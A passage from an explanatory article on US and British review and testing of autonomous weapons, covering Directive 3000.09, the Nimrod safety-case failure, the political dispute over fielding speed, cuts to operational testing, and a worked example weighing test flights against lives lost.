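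A commander therefore still has to make the judgment, but this drone's design makes that hard. The operator authorizes an attack before the drone has found a target, so nobody can weigh the harm from attacking that target. One remedy is to make the operator confirm each target. Another is to authorize attacks only for a short time, in a place where the commander knows there are no civilians. That knowledge can go out of date, for instance if refugees start using a desert track half an hour later.

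### What is known about current programs

The Pentagon discloses little about how it applies these rules. In 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming about the directive's use.

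The U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October 2025. These flights show that an authority cleared the aircraft to fly under test conditions, but not that anyone has approved them to select targets. They might not need that approval, since an operator might select every target.

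The secrecy has a reasonable purpose, because an enemy could exploit a weapon's limits if they were published. But the department could probably publish how many weapons it has reviewed, approved and rejected without revealing those limits. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the senior review is a demanding test or a formality.

Official descriptions of the policy can also mislead. A defense official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. This claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of a weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator action. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander might exercise by deciding where and when to activate the weapon.

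### British practice

Britain relies more openly on the assurance case. Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's standard for managing safety, requires a safety case, which is an assurance case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British military aircraft also fly under a Release to Service, which states the envelope within which the armed forces may operate them. The safety case has to support the limits of that envelope.

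In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and had been produced carelessly. People had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork. Britain then created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently. An autonomous system's assurance case could also miss key dangers if it were written mainly to get the system through a review.

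The Ministry of Defence issued further rules for AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. They cover AI across defense, including decision aids, which the American guidebook leaves out. Britain also reviews the legality of new weapons, as Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. The United States is not a party to that protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

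The two countries' policies on human control are similar, and both are vague. A 2022 British policy paper rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement." Both governments and 56 others have endorsed a 2023 declaration on military AI, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook. The declaration calls for AI with well-defined uses, testing within those uses throughout a system's life, and a means of deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. China, Russia and India had not endorsed it when the guidebook was published.

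### The dispute over speed

The Trump administration argues that the armed forces are adopting AI too slowly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June order calls for faster adoption to meet "surging demand", but also for fielded systems to be robust, steerable and controllable. The order doesn't specify whether the new version of Directive 3000.09 should require more or less testing. Its other provisions point toward fewer restrictions, and *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the order as a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's guardrails on military AI.

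Delay can be dangerous when an enemy adapts quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be outdated within six months and that the United States has to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Existing procedures can also be slow. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reported in November on a Pentagon memo meant to reform lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

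Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programs. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo of November 30 that sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's initial operations. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission statement emphasizes rapid production, scale and low cost, and does not mention testing.

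That date is 305 days after the memo. In the licensing example, testers needed about 300 days to support a license for one combination of wind and terrain. The command does not have to field a new weapon by October, and many of its drones will already have test records. But a program that began testing when the memo appeared would have little time to support more than a narrow license.

Critics accept that the armed forces need autonomous weapons but want to keep the reviews and tests. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth on June 12 to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing. He warns of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and says an enemy could deliberately trigger such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. An ally might then withdraw permission to use its bases or airspace,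 so causing one incident could help an enemy more than shooting down many drones.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. The Republican-majority Senate committee that approved stricter rules also urges the Pentagon, in the same bill, to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about changes to the directive, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, and that Congress could usefully protect the human role in decisions to use force. But he and Kahn criticize the Senate draft as dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation." They also point out that putting large language models into weapons would greatly increase the testing needed, with no clear benefit so far. If so, choosing narrow, well-bounded software is one way to field weapons faster without lowering the standard.

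Any standard also needs people to apply it. The Senate bill would make the director of operational testing responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered the office to cut its staff to 46 people. The services' own organizations carry out most of the tests, so these cuts would not reduce testing by the same proportion, but they would leave fewer independent experts to question a service's test plan or notice that its results don't support its claims.

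Testing capacity matters to both sides. Suppose an army loses one soldier in every 100 reconnaissance patrols and sends out 20 patrols a month. Replacing the patrols with a drone nine months earlier would save about two lives on average over 180 patrols. But if testers have flown the drone only 60 times, without a failure, its failure rate could still be almost 5 percent. If each failure led to one death, 180 flights could cause about nine deaths. The commander therefore cannot know from 60 flights whether fielding the drone early would save lives overall.

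At ten flights a day, testers could complete 900 more in three months. If none failed, the highest plausible failure rate would drop to about 0.3 percent, or fewer than one death in 180 flights. While the army waited, the patrols would result in an average of 0.6 deaths, which is reasonable to accept to avoid a much larger possible loss. If the testers could manage only a third as many flights a day, gathering the same evidence would take nine months, and the patrols would result in nearly two deaths.
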